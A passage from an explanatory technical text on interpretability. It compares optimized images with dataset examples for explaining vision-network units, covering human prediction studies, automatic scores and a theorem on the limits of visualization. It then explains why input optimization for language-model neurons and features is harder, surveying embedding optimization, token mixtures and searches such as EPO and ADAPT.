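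The results again suggest that newer networks aren't automatically easier to interpret. Six networks are too few to support Colin and colleagues' further claim that interpretability is independent of how well a network performs. A correlation of −0.77 between performance at dividing images into labelled regions and the plausibility of people's descriptions wasn't statistically significant. There is stronger evidence that people did better on networks whose features respond in small, well-defined areas. Because participants saw all three kinds of explanation together, the study can't show how much the MACO images contributed.

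### Tests without people

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing every unit of GoogLeNet with people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about 25,000 dollars. They published their data partly so that others could develop automatic tests. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) proposed a simulated version of the two-photograph task. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed the idea into a score for single units. In their version, a computed measure of visual similarity replaces the participant and picks the test picture that looks more like the strongly activating references. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, a web page for the same project, shows that the score reproduces the ranking of the nine networks.

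The 2026 control experiment makes that agreement less reassuring, because a score that matches the human results also matches whatever part of them comes from elimination.

Language models that can read images are another substitute. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), GPT-5.4 was given the 20 photographs that most activate a neuron in a CLIP model, with maps of where the neuron responds, and had to find the five activating photographs among ten new ones. It did clearly better than chance, but this version of the task was easy because the other five photographs came from the lower half of the neuron's activations. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) instead computes how clearly a unit's examples share a theme, and checks the measure against people's judgements.

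Automatic tests can help researchers decide which units to study first. They are less reliable for judging optimized images, which look unlike the photographs that similarity measures and language models mostly learn from. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) reports that evaluating synthetic images automatically with CLIP was less useful than trials with people.

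### How a network processes the images

An optimized image could also activate a unit through different units in earlier layers than photographs do. *Don't trust your eyes*, by Geirhos, Zimmermann and others, tests this on GoogLeNet's class outputs, for which it is known which photographs should activate each one. If a visualization of "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

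For each layer, the researchers compared the activations for pairs of images by rank correlation, which measures whether the same units are relatively strong in both. They then placed the visualizations on a scale:

$$\text{score} = \frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{vis}}$ is the average similarity between a visualization and photographs of its class, $s_{\text{same}}$ is the similarity between photographs of the same class, and $s_{\text{diff}}$ is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Suppose the similarity is 0.5 between two cat photographs, 0.3 between photographs of a cat and an aeroplane, and 0.35 between a cat photograph and a cat visualization. The score is then 0.25, because 0.35 is a quarter of the way from the different-class similarity to the same-class similarity.

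The score was about 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that a cat visualization was no more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of flowers or pizzas were. It rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images.

Low scores in the earliest layers are not very surprising, because an explanation of "cat" need not have the colours and edges of a photograph. The range of scores may also be narrow there, if two photographs of cats produce activations hardly more similar than those of a cat and a flower. Low scores in the middle layers are stronger evidence against the images, since units there respond to textures and parts of objects, which a good picture of a cat should contain. *Feature Accentuation*, described earlier, reported similar results for ordinary visualizations but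 far better scores for images that started from a photograph.

The conclusion is still too broad, because the evidence covers only the class outputs of one network and images made with one method. A unit in an early or middle layer has fewer layers before it, and so fewer alternative routes. People also predicted responses to photographs better with optimized images than without them, so the images must carry some information about natural inputs.

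Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualizations misleading while barely changing how it processes photographs.

### What a maximum can reveal

The same paper examines when a visualization is guaranteed to be informative. It treats a unit as a function $f$ that takes $d$ numbers between 0 and 1 and returns an activation between 0 and 1. The user receives perfect visualizations: the images with the highest and lowest possible activations, along with both activation values. From these, the user must predict $f(x)$ for any new image $x$.

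Guessing halfway between the two activations is never wrong by more than

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

The main theorem is that no other method of prediction can guarantee a smaller error if the user knows only that $f$ is a neural network. For any method and any unit, there is another unit with exactly the same visualizations for which the method is wrong by at least this much on some image. Knowing that the network was trained to fit its data as well as possible doesn't help. No method can even guarantee to tell whether $f(x)$ is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

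Two units with only two pixels show the problem:

$$f(x) = 0.9\,x_1 + 0.1\,x_2 \qquad f'(x) = 0.1\,x_1 + 0.9\,x_2$$

Two units with a two-pixel input both reach their maximum activation of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so their visualizations are identical. But if only the first pixel is white, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1.

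| What the user knows about the unit | Can the activation be predicted? | Is it nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| It belongs to a neural network | no | no |
| It never decreases when an input rises (monotonic) | no | no |
| It is convex | no | no |
| It changes no faster than a known limit | no | only if the limit is small |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | no | no |
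| It is a straight-line function of one input | yes | yes |
| It is constant | yes | yes |

How far the theorem applies in practice depends on its assumptions. It assumes perfect visualizations, which are better than real ones because an actual optimizer may stop at a local maximum. Other assumptions make the user's task harder than it usually is. In practice, users can look at several varied images and at photographs that produce middling activations. They also mostly want to predict responses to photographs, while the theorem allows the large error to occur on an image of pure noise.

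The best image also depends on how the image is limited. The example limits each pixel separately. If the optimizer instead limits the norm of the whole image to 1, the best images are (0.99, 0.11) for the first unit and (0.11, 0.99) for the second, which reveal the weights. This works for a weighted sum but not for a deep unit, whose activation can still vary in almost any way away from its maximum.

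The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that visualizations are informative, but it does not establish how often they are informative for networks that people actually train. The case with a known limit on how fast activations change may be the most useful in practice. Adversarial training makes activations change more slowly around training images, and people learned more from optimized images of the robust ResNet-50. However, the theorem requires a small limit everywhere, and nobody has shown that adversarially trained networks have one.

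### Replies to the criticism

Most of these tests used one family of recipes, a limitation that Borowski and colleagues note in their own study. MACO images helped people more than Fourier images, and *VITAL* reports that its images did well in tests with people. Accentuated photographs did slightly better than dataset examples, though in a task built around cases where those examples were likely to mislead. But all three methods take more from photographs than the 2017 method does: MACO uses their average magnitudes, VITAL uses their activations, and accentuation starts from a complete photograph. None of these experiments showed that people learn more from images optimized from noise than from photographs. The data support the claim that better recipes help, but not that a poor recipe is the only reason optimized images did worse.

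Another reply is that the images are meant to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then test. Geirhos and colleagues accept this use and recommend visualizations for exploring a network, but not for confirming a claim about it. Prediction tasks reveal little about how often a hypothesis survives later tests. The debugging benchmark in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* is closer to this use. People used images from nine synthesis methods to answer multiple-choice questions with eight options. Even with the best methods, they got fewer than 50 per cent right, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing. Attribution methods also did poorly on this task, even though they had data containing the relevant features. Synthesis methods don't need such data, so their images can suggest a hypothesis that no available photograph would. This reply has the best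 support of the three, provided the researcher tests the hypothesis.

Olah and colleagues also recommended looking at optimized images and dataset examples together. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in 2021 with five photographs and four optimized images, and the mixture did no better than either kind alone. Their task may have been too coarse to show a benefit, and the mixture contained fewer images of each kind. The case for using photographs to correct optimized images is stronger, as with the CLIP feature that looked like a crowd detector from its optimized image alone. Photographs are the better starting point for a researcher who has time for only one kind of image.

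## Why text has no equally clean counterpart

Researchers who study language models also rely mainly on real examples, which are passages of text that strongly activate a unit. They can optimize an input too, but the usual optimization loop depends on several properties of pixels that text lacks.

### Tokens and embeddings

A language model divides text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It uses each token's number to look up a list of learned values called an embedding. BERT, which Google published in 2018, has 30,522 tokens with embeddings of 768 values each. The layers that follow compute with these embeddings, much as a ViT computes with its patch vectors.

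Everything after the lookup is differentiable, so backpropagation yields a gradient for each embedding. But there is no gradient with respect to the token number, because no token number 417.3 exists. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so a ten-token input has

$$50{,}257^{10} \approx 10^{47}$$

possibilities, far too many to try. Their number isn't the real obstacle, though. A 224-pixel image with 256 levels per value has about $10^{362{,}500}$ possibilities, and gradient ascent still finds a strongly activating one in a few hundred steps, because it can move through them almost continuously.

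### What pixels have and tokens lack

An image file stores only 256 levels per value, but the optimizer can treat the values as continuous. Rounding a value between 0 and 1 to the nearest level moves it by at most 1/510. These errors have random signs and mostly cancel, so in the earlier example, where a coordinated change of 1/255 per value raised the activation by 5.9, rounding would typically change the activation by only about 0.004. Text has no such fine steps. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) point out in *What does BERT dream of?* that a pixel can change gradually from green to red, while nothing between the words "green" and "red" makes sense.

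A small change also leaves an image valid. If every pixel of a dog photograph gets slightly brighter, it is still a photograph of a dog. The smallest change to a text is one token, and replacing "now" with "not" reverses the meaning of "the doctor is now available". Some improvements also need two changes at once. Suppose a model splits "Einstein" into "Ein" and "stein" and "Newton" into "New" and "ton", and "Newton" would activate the unit more. A search that replaces one token at a time has to pass through "Newstein" or "Einton", which may activate the unit less than either name.

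Natural images have a simple average spectrum, which the Fourier parametrization and MACO use. The closest equally simple statistic for text is token frequency. Using it as a constraint would discourage rare fragments, but shuffling the words of a sentence leaves it unchanged. Judging whether words fit together requires something much closer to a full language model.

Finally, small shifts and rotations preserve what an image shows, so software can apply them at random to disrupt noise. In text, moving words around can change who does what, as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Replacing words with synonyms keeps the meaning but may remove what the unit detects. For example, one feature studied in *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) responds to the token "syn" and its spelling variants, which a synonym could not replace.

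### Optimizing the embeddings directly

The simplest adaptation treats embeddings like pixels. The optimizer changes them freely, and the software then replaces each one with the embedding of the nearest real token. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried this on Imaginet, a small network trained on 566,435 image captions. The optimized embeddings had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word. After the replacement, the resulting phrases activated the units less than the best phrases from a collection of captions.

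Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, measured the gap for 924 neurons in BERT. They optimized a single token for 5,000 steps and compared the result with every word in the vocabulary:

| | Optimized embedding | Most activating real word |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 42.5 | 1.28 |
| Average length of the vector | 21.8 | 16.9 |

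The best real word reached about 3 per cent of the optimized activation, and the difference in length is too small to explain this. The optimized embeddings had an average similarity of 0.124 to their nearest words. "Sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit", so 0.124 indicates hardly any relation in meaning. For one neuron, the three nearest words were "swollen", "triassic" and "skate". Replacing an embedding with its nearest word also gave the wrong word for 99.7 per cent of neurons, because another word activated the neuron more.

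Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons don't encode words. They also mention that the optimizer may have found adversarial inputs, as happens when optimizing raw pixels. The large gap in activation fits this explanation at least as well as the first. BERT never receives such embeddings when it reads text, so a neuron's response to them may have little to do with its normal function. The inputs were also only one word long, while a neuron may respond to a phrase.

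The method worked better with a more specific objective. For each of 100 words, the researchers selected the 250 neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's maximum, and optimized one input to activate them all. The word nearest to the result was the original in 67 per cent of cases, but in none when they used only 10 neurons. The test is partly circular, because the word determined which neurons to use, but it shows that gradient ascent can lead back to a real word when the objective specifies enough about it.

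### Mixtures of tokens

A second approach keeps the optimizer closer to real tokens. At each position, the input is a weighted mixture of all token embeddings, $\sum_v p_v e_v$, where $e_v$ is the embedding of token $v$ and the weights $p_v$ are positive and add up to one. The weights can change gradually, so gradient ascent works. The difficulty is to end with a single token instead of a mixture. For this, Poerner and colleagues used the Gumbel softmax:

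$$p = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\log q + g}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $q$ contains the weights that the optimizer adjusts, $g$ is random noise and $\tau$ is a temperature that falls during the run. Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1. Without the noise, lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the first token's weight above 0.999. The optimizer can therefore explore mixtures of tokens early in the run but has to settle on one token per position by the end. The noise makes it try different tokens along the way.

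On Imaginet, this gave significantly higher activations than a search through captions. The table shows two of the published examples, each with five words:

| Unit | Best phrase from captions | Optimized phrase |
|---|---|---|
| A food unit | "pizza a sandwich and appetizers" (48.4) | "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas" (64.5) |
| The unit that predicts "race" | "finish line at a horse" (9.5) | "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they" (13.3) |

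The optimized phrases were informative, even though nobody would write them. The second one mentions motorbikes as well as horses, which the best caption phrase didn't reveal. (The misspellings come from the network's own vocabulary.) The optimized phrases for units that predict visual features rarely contained words such as "a" and "and", which suggests that these words don't affect those units.

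Bäuerle and Wexler applied the same technique to BERT, with unreliable results. They took the ten sentences from a large collection that activated the neuron most and started each run from one of them. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570. Other runs ended with a lower activation than they started with, and the method sometimes failed even when only one word could change.

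Bäuerle and Wexler found two likely reasons. The first is that a token can work poorly in a mixture and still be the best choice alone. In one run, "hands" would have activated the neuron more than any other token at that position, but its weight became very small while the optimizer was still working with mixtures. As the temperature fell, the optimizer could no longer return to "hands", and the only options left were three word fragments, none of which activated the neuron strongly. The second is that the tokens most similar to the best one may not activate the neuron much. In another case, the neuron responded strongly to "for", but none of the tokens with similar embeddings was among the thirty that activated it most. Gradient ascent works poorly on such a neuron because nothing near the best token leads towards it.

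Reconstruction again worked better than maximization. When they searched for a sentence that reproduced all the activations of one layer, they recovered most of the original words from early layers. From some layers, they got related words, such as "interests" for "duties". A whole layer's activations constrain the input far more than a single neuron's activation does, as did those of the 250 neurons in the experiment by Baeumel and colleagues.

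### Estimating the effect of a swap

Other methods avoid mixtures and replace one real token with another. A ten-token input to GPT-2 has 502,560 possible single replacements, too many to test at every step. The gradient provides an estimate for all of them at once. If token $a$ at position $i$ gives way to token $b$, the activation $f$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta f \approx (e_b - e_a)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}$$

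where $\partial f/\partial e_i$ is the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position. The software needs only one backward pass to compute the gradients, and then one dot product per candidate.

This is a first-order approximation, which treats $f$ as a straight line between the two embeddings. Its error grows roughly with the square of the distance. For example, let $f(x) = x - x^2$ and start at 0, where the slope is 1. For a step of 0.01, the estimated change in $f$ is 0.01 and the actual change is 0.0099. For a step of 2, the estimated change is 2 and the actual change is $-2$.

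Swapping one token for another is a large step in embedding space. Two embeddings of length $\ell$ with a cosine similarity of $c$ are $\ell\sqrt{2(1-c)}$ apart. Assuming equal lengths, this distance is 81 per cent of the embedding length for "sofa" and "couch", and 130 per cent for "sofa" and "unit". Even a swap between near-synonyms therefore goes well beyond the range in which the gradient's linear approximation is likely to be accurate. A token search cannot take smaller steps when its gradient is unreliable, as an image optimizer can.

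Cardoso and colleagues measured how well the estimate works on 50 sparse autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They took prompts from earlier searches and tried new replacement tokens from the 1,024 with the best estimates. The replacements that raised the activation were spread almost evenly across the 1,024 ranks, so higher-ranked tokens were hardly more likely to succeed. But the highest ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain, because they contained a few exceptionally good tokens.

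When the language model proposed the replacements, some of the tokens that helped were near the very bottom of the estimated ranking, and these were mostly punctuation and formatting. But among tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, those with better estimates helped more often. The estimate is therefore useful for making a shortlist, but the software has to test each candidate on it with the real model.

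### Searching for fluent text

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, combine such a shortlist with a penalty for unnatural text. Without the penalty, the search tends to produce gibberish. Their method, evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO), maximizes

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda\, H(t) \qquad H(t) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \log p(t_{i+1} \mid t_1, \ldots, t_i)$$

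where $t$ is a prompt of $n$ tokens and $p$ is the probability that a language model gives to each token after the ones before it. $H$ is the cross-entropy of the prompt, and a lower value means more predictable text. If every token has a probability of 1/40, $H$ is about 3.7. This is also the average for 12-token passages from the Pile, a large text collection, with a standard deviation of 1.1.

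The right $\lambda$ differs from unit to unit, so the method uses eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10:

1. Start with eight prompts of 12 random tokens.
2. Compute the gradient for each prompt, and shortlist the 512 best-ranked tokens for every position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, and change one position in each copy to a random token from the shortlist.
4. Run all 256 copies through the model, and measure $f$ and $H$.
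5. For each of the eight values of $\lambda$, keep the copy with the highest $L_\lambda$, and return to step 2.

Every 30 rounds, the program discards all but one prompt, which helps it escape local maxima. A 300-round run tests 76,800 prompts and takes about 200 seconds on one graphics processor. By comparison, Lucid uses 512 steps for an image by default.

Two prompts for a neuron in Pythia-12B, an open language model, illustrate the tradeoff. The prompt "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" produces an activation of 7.34 and has a cross-entropy of 3.48. A garbled prompt that ends in "example," produces an activation of 10.16 and has a cross-entropy of 8.16. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the garbled prompt scores higher on the objective, 9.34 against 6.99. With $\lambda = 1$, the readable prompt scores higher, 3.86 against 2.00. Showing the researcher both kinds of prompt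 avoids having to choose between them in advance.

Both prompts contain "example", and the neuron also responds to "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". Combinations such as "ie for example", which are very rare in ordinary text, activate it even more. At a cross-entropy of about 4, the optimized prompts reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the best passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile. But finding these prompts took 60 runs from different starting points, and the highest activation per run varied from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run could easily have missed the pattern. Below an activation of 5, the neuron also responded to many unrelated prompts. For another neuron, in an early layer, the optimized prompts had no recognizable theme.

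The advantage over real text was smaller for random directions in the residual stream. With no limit on cross-entropy, the optimized prompts beat the best passages from 100 million tokens. When Thompson and colleagues counted only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, a range that includes most natural text of that length, the real passages did slightly better. Much of the gain from optimization for these directions therefore comes from text that people are unlikely to write.

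### The language model as a prior

The fluency penalty has the same purpose as a regularizer or a learned prior for images. It is most like an image generator, because both rely on a large model trained on real data. The table compares it with three image priors for a 224×224-pixel image.

| Prior | What it contains | Extra computation | What it can add to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier scale | one formula and an exponent | a Fourier transform per step | broad, smooth patterns |
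| MACO | 75,936 average magnitudes | a Fourier transform per step | cloudy filler |
| Image generator | a trained network | a pass through the generator per step | whole objects |
| Fluency penalty | a trained language model | a full pass for every candidate | common phrases, repetition |

If a unit responds to one word, the penalty pushes the search to surround that word with text that is likely under the language model. A reader may take that context for part of what the unit detects, just as an image generator can make a fur detector look like a dog detector. To reduce this risk, Thompson and colleagues try 32 replacements for each token after the search and record how far the activation falls. The exact token matters if even the best replacement lowers the activation sharply, and the token is probably filler if none of them does.

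Cross-entropy is also an imperfect measure of good writing. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, a set of tests for such methods, note that it favours generic sentences and repeated words and depends on which language model computes it. On a subset of prompts, it agreed closely with people's ratings of fluency (correlation 0.94). Still, they accept cross-entropies from 3 to 9, with a lower limit because very low values often indicate repetition. By the measurements on the Pile, 9 would be almost five standard deviations above the average for a 12-token passage. The comparison is rough because the language models differ, but a prompt within the limits can evidently be quite strange.

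It isn't clear that fluency makes the prompts easier to interpret. Thompson and colleagues found that larger scoring models gave more understandable results, but published no test with readers. Cardoso and colleagues had three people, one of them an author, rate prompts for 60 features from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). Adding a penalty with $\lambda = 1$ to GCG, a gradient-guided search that otherwise ignores fluency, made no significant difference to the ratings. Prompts with higher activation got better ratings, with a correlation of 0.645 for the search without a penalty.

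One possible reason is that these were sparse autoencoder features, which tend to represent one thing each. If a feature has a single meaning, a prompt may have to contain that meaning to activate it very strongly, whatever the surrounding text. This need not hold for a neuron with several meanings. The ratings also measure agreement with an explanation the raters had already seen, so they don't show how well someone could identify an unknown feature from the prompt alone.

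### Better searches

Recent work keeps the discrete search but uses language models more. Graham and colleagues tested two extensions of EPO on 205 sparse autoencoder features. In one, GPT-4o rewrites the current prompts every 50 rounds. In the other, the software keeps the quarter of the tokens that activate the feature most, plus a random selection of the rest, and a second language model fills the gaps. Both extensions replace several tokens at once, so the search can get from "Einstein" to "Newton" without passing through "Newstein".

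Among prompts within the fluency limits, plain EPO reached a higher activation than the best dataset examples on 95 per cent of the features, and the gap-filling version did so on 97 per cent. GPT-4o alone, given those examples and a description of the feature, usually wrote prompts that activated the feature less than the examples did. For one feature, which mostly responded to the number "1", the description was misleading. GPT-4o followed it, while the optimized prompts activated the feature strongly.

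Cardoso and colleagues' method, ADAPT, first builds prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability. It then alternates between replacements from the gradient shortlist and replacements generated by the model, and keeps three groups of prompts separate so that they don't converge on one solution. In tests on 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG for 70 per cent of the features and a higher activation than EPO for 79 per cent. Its prompts also received significantly higher interpretability ratings.

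The two studies rank the older methods, GCG and EPO, differently. GCG beat EPO on 63 per cent of features in the ADAPT study, but EPO beat GCG on 92 per cent in *ContextBench*. Much of the difference comes from scoring. *ContextBench* counts only prompts within its fluency limits, which exclude most GCG prompts, while the ADAPT study counts activation alone. The ADAPT study also gave GCG six independent attempts, but EPO's six prompts tended to become variations of one another. Neither study tested whether people could predict how a feature responds to new text, the kind of test that showed the limits of optimized images.

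### What researchers use instead

The standard method for text is to collect dataset examples. Software records each feature's activation on every token of a large text collection, and researchers read the passages that activate the feature most strongly, with the activating tokens highlighted. The public website Neuronpedia provides these passages for many open models, along with statistics and automatically written descriptions.

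The main reason is computing time, since one pass through the collection covers thousands of features at once, whereas optimization needs a separate run for each. ADAPT takes about 80 seconds per feature under good conditions. At that rate, the roughly 16,000 features in one layer's autoencoder would take about 15 days on a single graphics processor, and all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B would take more than a year.

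Passages have the same weaknesses as photographs, and the choice of dataset can also determine which concept a neuron appears to encode. Baeumel and colleagues describe a study by Bolukbasi and others in which BERT neurons seemed to encode a clear concept in one dataset and an entirely unrelated one in another.

Optimization is most useful when a researcher has few units to study or no precomputed passages for them, such as when studying a newly found direction or a combination of features. For example, ADAPT produced a prompt containing "Stark magnet" to activate two features together, one for Marvel films and one for magnets. Optimization can also test a description of a feature that was based on passages. In *ContextBench*, the best passages for one feature suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but optimized prompts activated it more by naming famous people from the past.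 Sometimes the prompt itself is the goal, as in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026), which searches for readable prompts that steer a model away from tendencies such as sycophancy.

Hypotheses about what a unit detects are also easier to test with text than with images. A researcher who suspects that a unit detects misspellings can type a few sentences with and without them and compare the activations. Producing two photographs that differ only in the suspected feature is usually much harder. An optimized prompt therefore only has to give the researcher an idea to test.

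Input optimization is possible for text, but it lacks a parametrization that takes little compute and doesn't depend on a particular model. Unlike the Fourier scale or MACO's magnitudes, the fluency penalty needs a trained language model. In EPO, that model must also split text into exactly the same tokens as the model under study, because otherwise their gradients can't be combined.
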